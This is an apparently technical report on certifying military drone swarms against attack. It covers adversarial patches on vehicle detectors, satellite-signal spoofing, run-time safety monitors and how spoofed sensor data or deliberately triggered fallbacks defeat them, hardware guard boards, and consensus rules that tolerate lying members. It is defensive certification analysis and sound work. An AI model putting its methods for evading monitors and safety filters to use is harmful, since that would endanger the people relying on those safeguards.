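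But 21 pairs are too few to establish that. Even if the true rate were the simulated 12.1 per cent, all 21 would fail about 7 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent upper limit is 13.3 per cent, which is above the simulated rate. The pairs also came from only seven camera positions, so they were not fully independent. If each position counted as one trial, the upper limit would be about 35 per cent. The decal did succeed once at closer range, outside the heights the test covered. Shrestha and colleagues make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

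*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports results for real cars filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up. In digital images, patterned strips around a car reduced the detector's confidence by 85.5 per cent on average, against 72.6 per cent for a patch on the roof. When the patterns were printed, the roof patch was more effective than the strips. On a side street, it cut confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level, while the strips cut it to between 43 and 75 per cent. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because a roof patch stays aligned with the car, whereas strips on the ground depend on exact placement and viewpoint.

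These results are stronger evidence that printed patches can work, but the detector was YOLOv3, an old model. The filming may also be several years old, because Woo and Lee credit the physical results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues. They give no physical result for an ordinary sheet of the same size, so some of the drop may have come from covering the roof. A certifier cannot take a single success rate from the two experiments. The eight aircraft need tests with their own recogniser, at the heights and angles from which they will observe.

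### DARPA's test programme

DARPA is trying to learn what such attacks do to military equipment outside the laboratory. Its Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme is building a red team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have not yet demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks remain largely unknown.

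The red team can combine methods. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* lists physical deception, attacks on AI, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, says in a DARPA article that nobody has fully explored how an opponent could combine such attacks to do real harm on the battlefield. A combined attack on the eight aircraft might use false satellite signals to shift their calculated positions and also place a dummy lorry where they will look, so that the image and the location appear to agree.

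DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes test exercises that each last at least seven days. The red team has to consider several sensors at once, since a pattern that fools an ordinary camera may do nothing to a thermal one. The exercises compare four levels of access to the target, from full knowledge of its software to almost none. This comparison is useful for certification because it shows how much more dangerous an opponent becomes after capturing an aircraft. The programme also plans to test whether poisoned training data causes failures in the field.

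SABER is less useful for judging a team of vehicles. DARPA told bidders to assume that the systems operate independently, with "no swarming", though it left open the possibility of experiments with swarming. The programme measures how effective the red team is and does not set a pass mark for the vehicles. Making the vehicles more robust is outside its scope, although their operators will receive feedback. Contractors need DARPA's approval to publish, so outsiders may learn little about the success rates.

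The work is still under way. BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. Defence authorities should therefore not expect complete results before 2028.

### What a spoofing requirement would have to specify

After White Sands, Shepard and colleagues proposed that regulators define four attacks that a laboratory could reproduce. A navigation system would pass if each attack either had no effect on it or triggered a warning. The rule would have applied to non-recreational civil drones over 18 pounds (about 8 kilograms) in national airspace. It would have covered the eight surveillance aircraft if they were civil and weighed 10 kilograms each, but not the Hornet Mini that the team had just spoofed.

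Fixed attacks make results comparable, and laboratory testing avoids the need for permission to disturb signals over a test range. But a system could pass this rule by raising alarms constantly, or by giving a warning after a 500-metre error. Manufacturers could also tune their filters to the four published cases. In a more recent project for the European Space Agency, Unifly and Nexovia ran live simulations of jamming and spoofing to evaluate certification schemes for drone traffic services. Wieczorek and Morier report that the prototype met most of its security requirements, but this result applies to the traffic service, not to the navigation of an aircraft team.

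A military buyer would have to specify much more in the contract, because it is unclear whether the security standards cover spoofing. The figures below are invented to show the level of detail needed for the eight aircraft.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Forms of attack | Sudden jumps, and drifts of 0.1 to 5 metres per second |
| Aircraft affected | One, three, or all eight with the same shift |
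| Conditions | Straight flight, turns, and the minutes after jamming forces a receiver into a backup mode |
| Largest permitted error | An alarm before any calculated position is 50 metres wrong |
| Response | Navigate without satellites for 20 minutes, and mark as doubtful every vehicle report since the last reliable position check |
| False alarms | Fewer than one per 100 flight hours with honest signals |
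| Evidence | 59 successful trials in a row for each combination of attack, aircraft and conditions |

The rule about earlier reports is easy to overlook, but stopping the drift does not correct locations that have already been sent. If the alarm comes two minutes after the attack begins, commanders may already have received several wrong locations.

Testers would need to measure the false alarm rate separately. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below one per 100 hours, they would need about 300 hours without a false alarm. The eight aircraft could accumulate that in 37.5 hours of flying together, if their false alarms were independent. Spoofing trials would take longer, because even six combinations at 59 trials each come to 354. Testers could run most of those in a laboratory and repeat a sample in flight to check whether the results hold with reflections, vibration and weather.

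If testers tried only a drift of 1 metre per second, the hovering drone with a filter and a camera would meet this requirement, because its largest error would be 49 metres, just under the limit. At 3 metres per second, the error could reach 108 metres and the drone would fail. The authority could publish the range of attacks but choose the rates and starting times at random for each trial, so that manufacturers would have to defend against the whole range.

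## A safety monitor for drone swarms based on civil aircraft methods

An alarm for false satellite signals is useful only if the aircraft then responds safely. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026) propose giving each drone a small, separate safety computer that can override the swarm software and tell the other drones what has failed so that they can take over the work. The proposal, from Mälardalen University in Sweden, applies ARP4754B, the civil standard for developing aircraft systems, to the way a swarm redistributes its tasks. The researchers calculate that the design could meet a civil safety target if the monitor catches more than 99.91 per cent of dangerous faults. Their calculation covers random faults, but an opponent can search for faults the monitor misses.

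### How run-time assurance works

The proposal is a form of run-time assurance, which began with a 1990s design called Simplex. An untrusted controller flies the aircraft in normal conditions while a monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to breach a safety limit. A switching rule determines when a verified fallback controller takes over to bring the aircraft back to safety. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs et al., 2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

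Suppose one of the eight surveillance aircraft must stay inside a boundary. At 25 metres per second and a 30-degree bank, it needs about 110 metres to turn away, and it travels another 25 metres if switching to the monitor takes one second. If the monitor takes control 150 metres from the boundary, this leaves a margin of about 15 metres. Engineers have to verify the distance, the switch and the turn, but not the software that was flying the aircraft before the switch. This is why Britain's MAA recommends monitors for early uses of AI.

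ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) turned this design into an industry standard. The untrusted part can be a neural network, or a commercial product whose maker lacks the usual aviation evidence. Developers must build the trusted parts to the assurance level that a safety assessment requires. They can then change the untrusted part after certification with less repeated work.

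ASTM added an input manager, which checks data from unassured sources before the monitor uses them, for example by comparing independent measurements. It also defined coverage as the conditions in which the monitor can detect a problem and a fallback can handle it. An engine failure that the monitor detects is therefore not covered if no fallback can land the aircraft.

NASA has flight-tested part of this approach. In the tests Ancel (2024) describes, a safety system ran independently of an unassured autopilot and could start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot. But ASTM wrote its standard "with a single RTA System in mind", and Giacomossi and colleagues object that the standard provides no way to inform the rest of a swarm why one drone has switched to its fallback.

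### From hazards to a health vector

Giacomossi and colleagues use the example of a search-and-rescue mission over thinly populated country, beyond the operator's sight. They start with the hazards and take their safety targets from civil aviation.

| Hazard | Severity | Target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Several drones collide with each other or the ground | Catastrophic | Below 10⁻⁹ |
| Someone takes unauthorised control of the swarm | Catastrophic | Below 10⁻⁹ |
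| One drone crashes out of control | Hazardous | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| The command link fails | Major | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| The swarm misses what it is searching for | Minor | Below 10⁻³ |

A single crash counts as hazardous even over empty land, because an out-of-control drone could stray into civil airspace or hit other drones before crashing. For the eight surveillance aircraft, failing to spot a vehicle in the valley would belong in the last row.

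The next step is to assign each function an assurance level. The safety monitor gets level B, the second highest. The flight-control software gets level C and runs on two redundant channels. Nobody can predict the swarm software well enough to certify it at a high level, so it gets level D, on the argument that the monitor checks its commands before the drone carries them out.

The monitor reduces many sensor readings to a "health vector" with one entry each for navigation, propulsion and communications. Each entry is nominal, degraded or failed. Three safety contracts link the readings to these entries and to a mandatory response.

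| Contract | Trigger | New rating | Compulsory response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | A motor's speed differs too much from the command, or battery voltage is too low | Degraded | Limit the drone's speed |
| Navigation | The satellites' geometry gives too imprecise a position | Failed | Land |
| Communications | Regular messages from the swarm stop, or the signal is too weak | Failed | Return to base |

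Each contract holds only while the monitor has power and the sensors are working. The monitor has its own hardware and a dedicated data channel, so a flood of messages on the drone's main network cannot block its commands.

The neighbours use the health vector to divide up tasks. Each drone bids for a task, with a higher bid the farther away it is, and the lowest bid wins. A degraded drone's bid is infinite for tasks that need agility, so it never wins them, but it can still compete to serve as a radio relay. In the example, a motor loses 40 per cent of its thrust. The monitor detects the fault within 50 milliseconds and limits the drone's speed within 100. By 500 milliseconds the neighbours have divided up its search area, and the damaged drone becomes a relay.

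Giacomossi and colleagues estimate that a drone with the worst motor fault becomes unrecoverable after 80 to 150 milliseconds, and they use this to support a 100-millisecond limit. But their figures for a typical 10-kilogram drone work out to about 93 milliseconds, so a monitor that used the full 100 would be slightly too late. They leave the exact value to hardware tests. Nobody has built or flown the monitor yet.

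### The reliability calculation

The reliability model has three states. In the nominal state, everything works. In the degraded state, a fault has occurred, but the monitor has detected it and the drone is still under control. In the hazardous state, the drone crashes because the monitor either missed a fault or itself failed.

Giacomossi and colleagues assume that a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours (10⁻⁴ per hour) and that the monitor's own hardware fails undetected once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸). If C is the monitor's coverage, here meaning the share of faults that it catches, the crash rate is approximately:

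10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸

This stays below the target of 10⁻⁷ only if the share of missed faults is less than 0.0009, so C must exceed 0.9991. Putting other values of C into the same formula shows how much the result depends on it.

| Coverage | Faults missed | Crashes per flight hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 times too high |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 times too high |
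| 0.9991 | 1 in about 1,100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | At the limit |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | A fifth of the limit |

A monitor that catches 90% of faults would allow one crash per 100,000 flight hours instead of one per ten million. At that rate, a team of eight would lose an aircraft about every 12,500 hours of flying together. If better flight computers failed only once in a million hours, catching 91% of faults would be enough.

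Giacomossi and colleagues consider the required coverage of 0.9991 consistent with level B designs in which two processors check each other, but they leave the proof to later experiments. To demonstrate that coverage with 95 per cent confidence, testers would have to inject about 3,330 faults in a mix like that seen in service, and the monitor would have to catch them all. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) reports a detector, built from rules and machine learning, that caught 93.84 per cent of simulated faults on average. That detector does a different job from a pair of processors, so its result cannot be used to predict how well this monitor would perform. But the same coverage here would put the crash rate at about 60 times the target.

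The model also leaves out some failures. Its main failure rate is for the flight computer, and it has no separate rate for motor faults, the subject of the worked example. It assumes that the monitor and the mission computer fail independently, which would not be true if they shared a power supply or a clock. It also leaves out a second failure while a damaged drone is flying home. Giacomossi and colleagues put the probability of that at up to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a ten-minute return and describe this as below the target, although it is 170 times larger. They are still right that the risk is small enough to ignore, because it can only follow a first failure, and multiplying by the 10⁻⁴ rate of first failures gives about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

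### The monitor under attack

Coverage is an average over random faults, but an opponent can repeat any input that the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor catches 99.95 per cent of random faults, which comfortably meets the target, but an opponent uses an input the monitor misses to bring down a drone once every 1,000 flight hours. The crash rate is then 10⁻³ per flight hour, ten thousand times the target, and catching more random faults would hardly change it.

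In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) works out what a monitor needs to withstand false measurements. The paper is about mobile phone networks, but the reasoning also applies to drones. Earlier guarantees assume that the monitor's measurements are either perfect or subject to random errors whose rate engineers can estimate, but errors introduced by an opponent have no such rate. Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, a monitor can withstand q false sources only if the remaining sources would still show whether the system is safe after any 2q were removed.

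To withstand one false source of position data, a drone needs three independent sources, such as a satellite receiver, a camera matched to a map, and radio ranging to ground beacons. If there are only two and they disagree, the monitor cannot determine which is wrong. Three satellite receivers would count as only one source. When there are too few sources, a better detector does not help, because an opponent can make a safe flight and an unsafe one produce identical measurements. The requirement is easier to meet if designers know which sensors an opponent cannot reach. If those sensors are enough to show whether the drone is safe, the monitor can tolerate false data from all the others.

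The navigation contract falls well short of this. It tests how well the satellites are spread across the sky, which affects precision. A spoofer who imitates the real satellites leaves that spread unchanged, so the contract does not trigger. The drone's navigation filter provides another check, but it can accept a slow drift, as in the hovering drone example. In the boundary example, suppose a spoofer makes an aircraft's calculated position 300 metres farther inside the boundary than it really is. When the monitor takes over, supposedly 150 metres inside, the aircraft is already 150 metres outside, and it would be about 285 metres outside before it turned back.

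Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, examine an attacker who controls all of a system's sensors and keeps each false reading just below the alarm threshold. Their simulation shows that such an attack can deactivate a safety filter without raising an alarm. If engineers set the threshold high enough to prevent all false alarms, the guaranteed limit on the error is at least as loose under attack as in normal operation, and usually looser. The designers must then accept some false alarms, add a larger safety margin, or make the system rely less on its sensors. The error can grow without limit if the system does not settle back to a fixed state by itself, as is the case for a free-flying drone's position.

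An attack can also be too small to endanger any aircraft yet still disrupt the mission. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) warns that an adversary who knows about the monitor can reduce the spoofing until positions look almost normal and still influence which robot gets which task. In the bidding system described above, a drone 500 metres from a task should lose to one 400 metres away. If a spoofer makes the farther drone's calculated position 150 metres closer to the task, that drone wins the bid while its health vector remains nominal.

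Giacomossi and colleagues propose authenticated encryption to prevent unauthorised control, but this does not exclude a captured drone with genuine keys. Even a valid command can cause harm. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes earlier research in which apparently harmless commands in MAVLink, a common drone protocol, made aircraft crash, and reports that such attacks are extremely difficult to detect with modern run-time monitors.

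### When the fallback helps the opponent

A monitor can work as designed and still help an opponent. If a jammer cuts only the link to the operator, the swarm in this design continues its mission and the drones replan among themselves. If it also cuts the links between the drones, they all return to base, each at its own reserved height to reduce the risk of collisions, and the valley is left unwatched. If jamming makes the satellite position too imprecise, the navigation contract requires the drone to land wherever it is, and the enemy may capture it with its keys and software.

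This can happen without any false messages, because the monitor correctly detects a lost link that the opponent deliberately caused. Al-Eryani makes the general point that an adversary who can cause the trigger condition controls the switch, however good the monitor is.

At a light show in Melbourne in July 2023, as many as 440 of 500 drones attempted emergency landings in the Yarra River after a technical glitch, and the operators lost almost 350 of them, according to TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*. Nobody had attacked the show, but the same condition triggered the same response in hundreds of aircraft, and a jammer might do the same.

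ASTM allows designers to choose a fallback that continues part of the mission. After losing their links, the eight aircraft might navigate by camera and inertial sensors for ten minutes, then leave one at a time by different routes. An opponent would gain less by triggering this fallback than by triggering a turn for home. But engineers would have to verify much more, and the fallback would lose the simplicity that justified trusting it.

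### Monitoring the whole fleet

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi proposes "secure runtime assurance", which monitors the swarm at three levels. Each drone checks its own telemetry, software activity, hardware and communications. A more capable "fog drone" combines reports from its neighbours, and a ground station oversees the whole mission. Each drone can also carry a second flight controller that monitors the first and takes over if an intruder compromises it.

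The system grades each problem from A to D. A badly calibrated sensor is an A, while GPS jamming that affects part of the swarm is a C. An attack on the whole control system is a D, which the system reports directly to the ground station.

Comparing drones could expose a false position that looks plausible on one aircraft, unless the spoofer has shifted the whole team together. But the design has two weaknesses against a capable opponent. The most serious alerts need the ground link, which is an obvious target for jamming. TII also relies on machine learning to detect anomalies, so assessors would have to trust a component that they cannot fully verify, which is the problem Simplex was meant to avoid.

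TII published this design in March 2024 without test results. A year later, TII's *A Testing Framework for E2E Zero Trust, Secure, Resilient, and Safe Autonomous* set out four test phases, from single components through two kinds of simulation to flight. It suggested that secure runtime assurance "might benefit" from this testing, for example from injecting faults into the flight controller. It also listed reliable communication under deliberate jamming as a problem that test methods still had to address.

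### Putting the last safeguard outside software

Researchers in Germany and Italy object that a software monitor can itself be attacked. In Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi's *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (2026), software coordinates the swarm, but an analogue circuit board sits between each vehicle's controller and its motors. Separate circuits limit thrust, tilt, closeness to obstacles, electrical current and temperature. They work in parallel, and any one can block or restrict a command. The circuits have no program, so an intruder who controls all the software still cannot reprogram them.

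In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) tested this architecture, called Guarded Swarms, in a simulation of two drones and a ground vehicle defending a coast. The simulation ran real autopilot code and used a software stand-in for the analogue board. They attacked the simulated system in several ways and ran each version ten times.

| Attack | Condition | Result |
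|---|---|---|
| Compromised control software steers a drone at a building | That software is supposed to obey the board's veto | 10 collisions in 10 runs |
| The same | A separate gate enforces the veto | No collisions |
| Forged sensor data show a target that does not exist | The operator approves the mission | 10 missions launched |
| The same | The operator refuses | No missions launched |
| Someone stops the board's clock at zero | All sensors are healthy | The vehicle stays grounded in all 10 runs |
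| Someone freezes the clock at a plausible time | The sensors stop sending data | The board fails to notice in all 10 runs |

The first two rows are the most useful result for a certifier. They differ only in whether the compromised software could ignore the board, so an assessor should check both whether a monitor detects the danger and what carries out its commands. In Giacomossi and colleagues' design, the monitor sends its overrides to the flight-control software, so an intruder who reached that software might be able to ignore them.

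Two drones collided when there was no attack, because the instructions they were following were dangerous in combination. An early version kept issuing new missions for the same target and gave each mission to the nearest drone. As the target moved, both drones received the task and converged on it. The safety board was active but could sense obstacles only straight ahead, and the drones approached each other from above, below and the side. The researchers fixed the fault by assigning each target only once.

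Ten runs are also very few. Borghoff and colleagues calculate that ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 28 per cent, while Giacomossi and colleagues' monitor may miss fewer than one fault in 1,100. The simulated board ran on the same computer as the software it was guarding, so the experiment could not test physical independence, the main claim for the design. The team is pursuing hardware separately in Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi's *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (2026). That paper also proposes moving the coordination rules into programmable chips, but it presents no complete prototype and no measurements.

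One of the proposed circuits lands the vehicle or shuts it down if a radio guard tone disappears. This protects against a runaway drone, but an opponent could bring down the whole swarm by jamming the tone, without breaking into any drone's systems. A military version would need to omit that circuit or give it a less drastic response.

A convincing hardware test would fit a physical board to a drone, fly it inside a netted enclosure like the one in TII's test plan, and give attackers control of everything except the board. If several hundred attempts failed to make the drone hit an obstacle, the case for analogue safeguards would be much stronger. The board would still not stop a drone from flying smoothly to the wrong valley and reporting that it was watching the assigned one.

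## A safety case for swarm behaviour, and the problem of hostile members

A safety monitor can keep each aircraft from hitting something, but it provides little evidence that the group as a whole will behave acceptably. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a six-stage process for building that evidence into a safety case. The process adapts AMLAS, the York method for learned components, to cover emergent behaviour instead of machine learning. AERoS deals thoroughly with robots that break down, but its requirements do not cover a fully working robot that sends false reports. Research on how a group can reach agreement despite such members fills part of that gap.

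### Six stages in a cloakroom

AERoS uses the example of a public cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 guests, where small robots collect, store and return jackets. Each robot follows its own rules, using its sensors and messages from robots within five metres, and the traffic in the room emerges from those rules.

In the first stage, developers define the scope. They describe the room and the robots, list hazards such as a blocked route, and trace how a fault in one robot could spread through its neighbours until it endangers people. In the second stage, they turn the hazards into numerical requirements.

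| Subject | Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | No faults | Fewer than one a day at over 0.5 metres per second |
| Collisions | 10% of the robots lose all communication | Serious collisions rise by less than 0.1% over a day |
| Collisions | Half the wheel motors fail on 50% of the robots | The same 0.1% limit |
| Collisions | Faulty operation | Fewer than two serious collisions a day |
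| Blocking | Normal operation | Fewer than 10% of the robots stand still outside the delivery area |
| People | A guest is within 3 metres | Robots move at less than 0.25 metres per second |
| People | 10% of the robots lose all communication | Encounters with people rise by less than 10% |

A safety engineer reviewed these requirements, and the researchers tested nearly all of them in a simulated copy of their four-metre-square laboratory. Setting limits for the whole group is the most useful idea in AERoS, because a swarm could block a door even if every robot in it met its own specification.

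Testers would find it very hard to measure a 0.1 per cent rise in serious collisions in a swarm that has fewer than one a day. To distinguish a rise that small from chance, they would need to count about five million collisions with the fault and as many without it. The absolute limit of two collisions a day is much easier to check.

In the third stage, developers specify the test data. They must repeat the simulations for every type of fault and spread them evenly across environments, so that easy conditions do not dominate the results. They also limit the information available to each robot, since a rule that works only when every robot has complete information would fail in a real building. In the fourth stage, engineers design the rules for individual robots, which they may write by hand, copy from nature or evolve by computer.

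The fifth stage is verification, which uses a method suited to each requirement. For example, a broken wheel is easier to study on a robot or in a physics simulator, while a mathematical model is better for calculating how long robots stand still. In the last stage, developers install the software on real robots, record where they expect reality to differ from the tests, and run realistic trials in which they can shut down the whole swarm.

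As in AMLAS, each stage contributes part of the safety case. Abeywickrama and colleagues intend the process for airborne swarms too, but they illustrate it only with the cloakroom and do not work through a complete safety case.

### What the cloakroom robots did

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested some of the requirements on five robots moving three carriers in an arena 3.7 metres square. No robot was allowed to enter a red zone in front of a fire exit, and only one at a time could be in the surrounding amber zone. Each trial lasted 200 seconds.

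The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed physics simulator and five with real robots. They also used model checking, in which a program explores every state of a mathematical model to check whether the model can break a rule. All the methods showed that the swarm violated the fire-exit requirement.

| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
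|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |

The real robots spent over 50 per cent more time in the red zone than the detailed simulation had predicted, and crowded the amber zone for four times as long. A certifier who had relied on the simulation would have known about the fault but underestimated it. Five trials are too few for a precise comparison, and the cameras lost track of the robots 10 to 21 per cent of the time.

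The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers built their mathematical models from the simulation data. A mistake in a simulator would carry over into the model checking, so only the real robots provide an independent check.

Model checking still helped find design problems. In the simple simulation, the robots spent more time avoiding one another than working, which could leave them dodging indefinitely. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest random time limits on avoidance and a radio beacon to keep robots away from the exit, but had not tested them. They also name adversarial environments as a challenge for later work on generating swarm controllers automatically.

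### Later work with aircraft

Outdoor evidence from flying swarms is rare. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers on swarms and multi-robot systems. Only 8 per cent included an outdoor experiment, and 1 per cent used more than three uncrewed aircraft.

Their own tests used eight quadcopters. Twice a second, each aircraft calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast the box to the others. If a neighbour's box overlapped its own, the aircraft braked and hovered. To force collisions, the researchers used the ground station to direct all the aircraft to the same point at the same height. The aircraft detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before impact.

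They did this even though about 40 per cent of the messages never arrived. If losses are independent, an aircraft that is sent five warnings has about a 99 per cent chance of receiving at least one (1 − 0.4⁵). A jammer that blocked 90 per cent of messages would reduce that to 41 per cent. The eight surveillance aircraft would also need a different response, because fixed-wing aircraft cannot brake and hover.

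The flights by Phillips and colleagues are the kind of evidence that the last two stages of AERoS call for, although the team did not write a safety case. Giacomossi and colleagues took the argument for aircraft further by proposing a safety monitor, though only on paper. Neither project tested a member that deliberately sends false data. In the quadcopter system, a hostile aircraft could broadcast a box that overlaps every other aircraft's and stop the whole team without going near it. It could also broadcast a distant box while flying straight at a neighbour.

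### A requirement for an aircraft that lies

The cloakroom requirement for lost communication covers robots that stop sending messages, which their neighbours can notice, but not a hostile member that keeps sending plausible ones. A swarm could therefore pass the requirement with 10 per cent of its robots silent and still fail if one robot sends false messages.

A version for the eight surveillance aircraft might read as follows, with invented limits:

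> While an opponent controls one aircraft, holds its genuine keys and chooses every message it sends, the other seven shall not collide with one another. That aircraft's reports shall also not cause them to leave any part of the area unwatched for more than five minutes.

The requirement specifies one aircraft because 10 per cent of eight aircraft is less than one. It also replaces the percentage rise with absolute limits. Its second sentence covers the mission, since an aircraft that sends false data may do more harm by leaving a valley unwatched than by causing a crash.

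The team could meet the five-minute limit by having its aircraft exchange areas every five minutes, so that a hostile member could neglect each area only until its replacement arrived. With areas 1.5 kilometres apart, an aircraft flying at 25 metres per second would spend one minute of every five in transit. The designers would have to shorten each watch slightly to stay within the limit, and the team would lose some surveillance time even when no member was hostile.

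Flight trials alone are not enough to verify the collision limit. About 300 trials without a collision would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than one such flight in 100 ends in a collision. The trials would also cover only the false numbers the testers thought of. A mathematical guarantee can cover every false number an opponent might send, as long as its assumptions hold.

### Discarding the extremes

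Teams often need to agree on a number, such as a common height, a speed or the position of a vehicle. In ordinary consensus, each aircraft repeatedly averages its own value with those it receives. A single hostile member can pull the whole team to any value it chooses by repeatedly sending that value.

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a simple defence called W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. The designers first choose F, the largest number of hostile members they want to tolerate. At each step, every honest aircraft does the following:

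1. It sorts the values it has received.
2. It discards the F largest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
4. It averages what remains with its own value. The weights may differ, but each must stay above a fixed minimum and they must add up to one.

Suppose an aircraft's own value for the common height is 100 metres and it receives 98, 101, 102, 99, 100, 103 and 400. The plain average of all eight numbers is 137.9 metres. With F = 1, the aircraft discards 400 and 98, and the average of the remaining six is 100.8 metres.

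The aircraft does not need to know who is lying, but this protection requires it to discard the honest report of 98 along with the false one. With F = 3 it would discard five of its seven reports, so choosing a large F for safety wastes a lot of honest information.

The rule also guarantees that, with no more than F hostile members, the honest aircraft stay within the range of their own starting values. In this example they stay between 98 and 103 metres whatever the hostile member sends, though it can still influence where they settle within that range. If all eight aircraft hear one another, the honest ones settle at about 100.8 metres when the hostile member always reports 400, and at 100.0 when it always reports zero.

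That is harmless for a common height, but it would matter more if honest estimates of a vehicle's position were spread over 500 metres. The rule also cannot check a claim that only one member can make, such as a hostile aircraft's report that it is watching a valley, because there are no other reports to average.

### How many liars a team can tolerate

The aircraft can all stay within the honest range and still fail to agree. Suppose the eight aircraft form two groups of four, one starting at 100 metres and the other at 120, and F is 2. Each aircraft receives reports from the other three in its own group and from two in the other group. It discards the two reports from the other group as extreme, so the groups never agree, even though every report is honest.

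This network is well connected by the usual measure, because an opponent would have to remove five aircraft to split it in two. LeBlanc and colleagues show that W-MSR needs a different property, which they call robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of members, at least one group contains a member that hears at least r members outside that group.

A stricter version, (r, s)-robustness, requires at least one of the following to be true for every two non-overlapping groups:

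- Every member of the first group hears at least r members outside it.
- Every member of the second group hears at least r members outside it.
- The two groups together contain at least s members that each hear at least r others outside their own group.

How much robustness a team needs depends on what the attacker can do. LeBlanc and colleagues call a hostile member malicious if it sends the same false value to everyone, and Byzantine if it can send different values to different neighbours. A Byzantine member is more dangerous because it can send each half of a divided team the value that half already holds.

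| Attacker | Condition for guaranteed agreement | Hostile members tolerated among eight fully linked aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, at most F in the whole team | The network is (F+1, F+1)-robust; this is both necessary and sufficient | 3 |
| Malicious, at most F among any honest member's neighbours | (2F+1)-robustness is sufficient; (F+1)-robustness is necessary | 3, because every aircraft is a neighbour of every other |
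| Byzantine, at most F in the whole team or among any honest member's neighbours | The honest members' own network is (F+1)-robust; this is both necessary and sufficient | 2 |

These conditions apply to a network whose links do not change. The malicious model fits the eight aircraft only if each one sends the same message to every listener, as a radio broadcast normally does. A captured aircraft could also send individually addressed messages or use a directional antenna, so a certifier should assume the Byzantine limit of two unless the design prevents this.

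Checking robustness means examining every pair of groups. Eight aircraft have 3,025 such pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly, but 50 aircraft have more than 10²³. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) calls the check computationally prohibitive for large networks and notes that W-MSR needs an estimate of how many members are hostile. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) offers a test that needs less computation, based on the smallest number of neighbours that any honest robot has. That test is sufficient but not necessary, so a network could fail it and still be robust enough.

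*Resilient Networking in Formation Flying UAVs* (2020) applied W-MSR to a formation with two misbehaving aircraft. The honest aircraft kept their formation with W-MSR but failed to keep it with ordinary consensus, even when the network remained well connected.

### An experiment with hostile robots

*Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots* (Cavorsi, Akgün and colleagues, 2023) tested a different defence on physical robots. The robots drove on a model road network and told a central computer whether roads were congested, and the computer had to reach a decision from their reports. The experiment used a Sybil attack, in which an attacker invents extra identities to gain more votes, and more than half of the reporting identities were malicious.

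The central computer examined the radio signals as well as the reports. Messages that claim to come from different robots but share one transmitter tend to have similar signal patterns, which is some evidence about whether each sender is unique. One method first chose which robots to trust and then weighed their reports, and it decided wrongly 30.5 per cent of the time. The other estimated the robots' trustworthiness, the attackers' strategy and the state of the road together, and it decided wrongly 29 per cent of the time.

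This is impressive against a hostile majority, which W-MSR could not withstand. If congested and clear roads were equally common, guessing would be wrong half the time. But a commander could not order an attack on information that is wrong almost three times in ten. The mathematics also assumes that malicious robots do not cooperate, whereas an opponent would probably coordinate them. A captured aircraft that uses only its own identity has a unique signal, so this test would give little reason to distrust it.

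### One aircraft, several identities

Invented identities also undermine W-MSR, because it tolerates at most F hostile identities, and one aircraft may have several. In the height example, suppose the hostile aircraft invents three more members that also report 400 metres. With F = 1, the honest aircraft discards only one of the four false reports, and its average rises to 200.6 metres.

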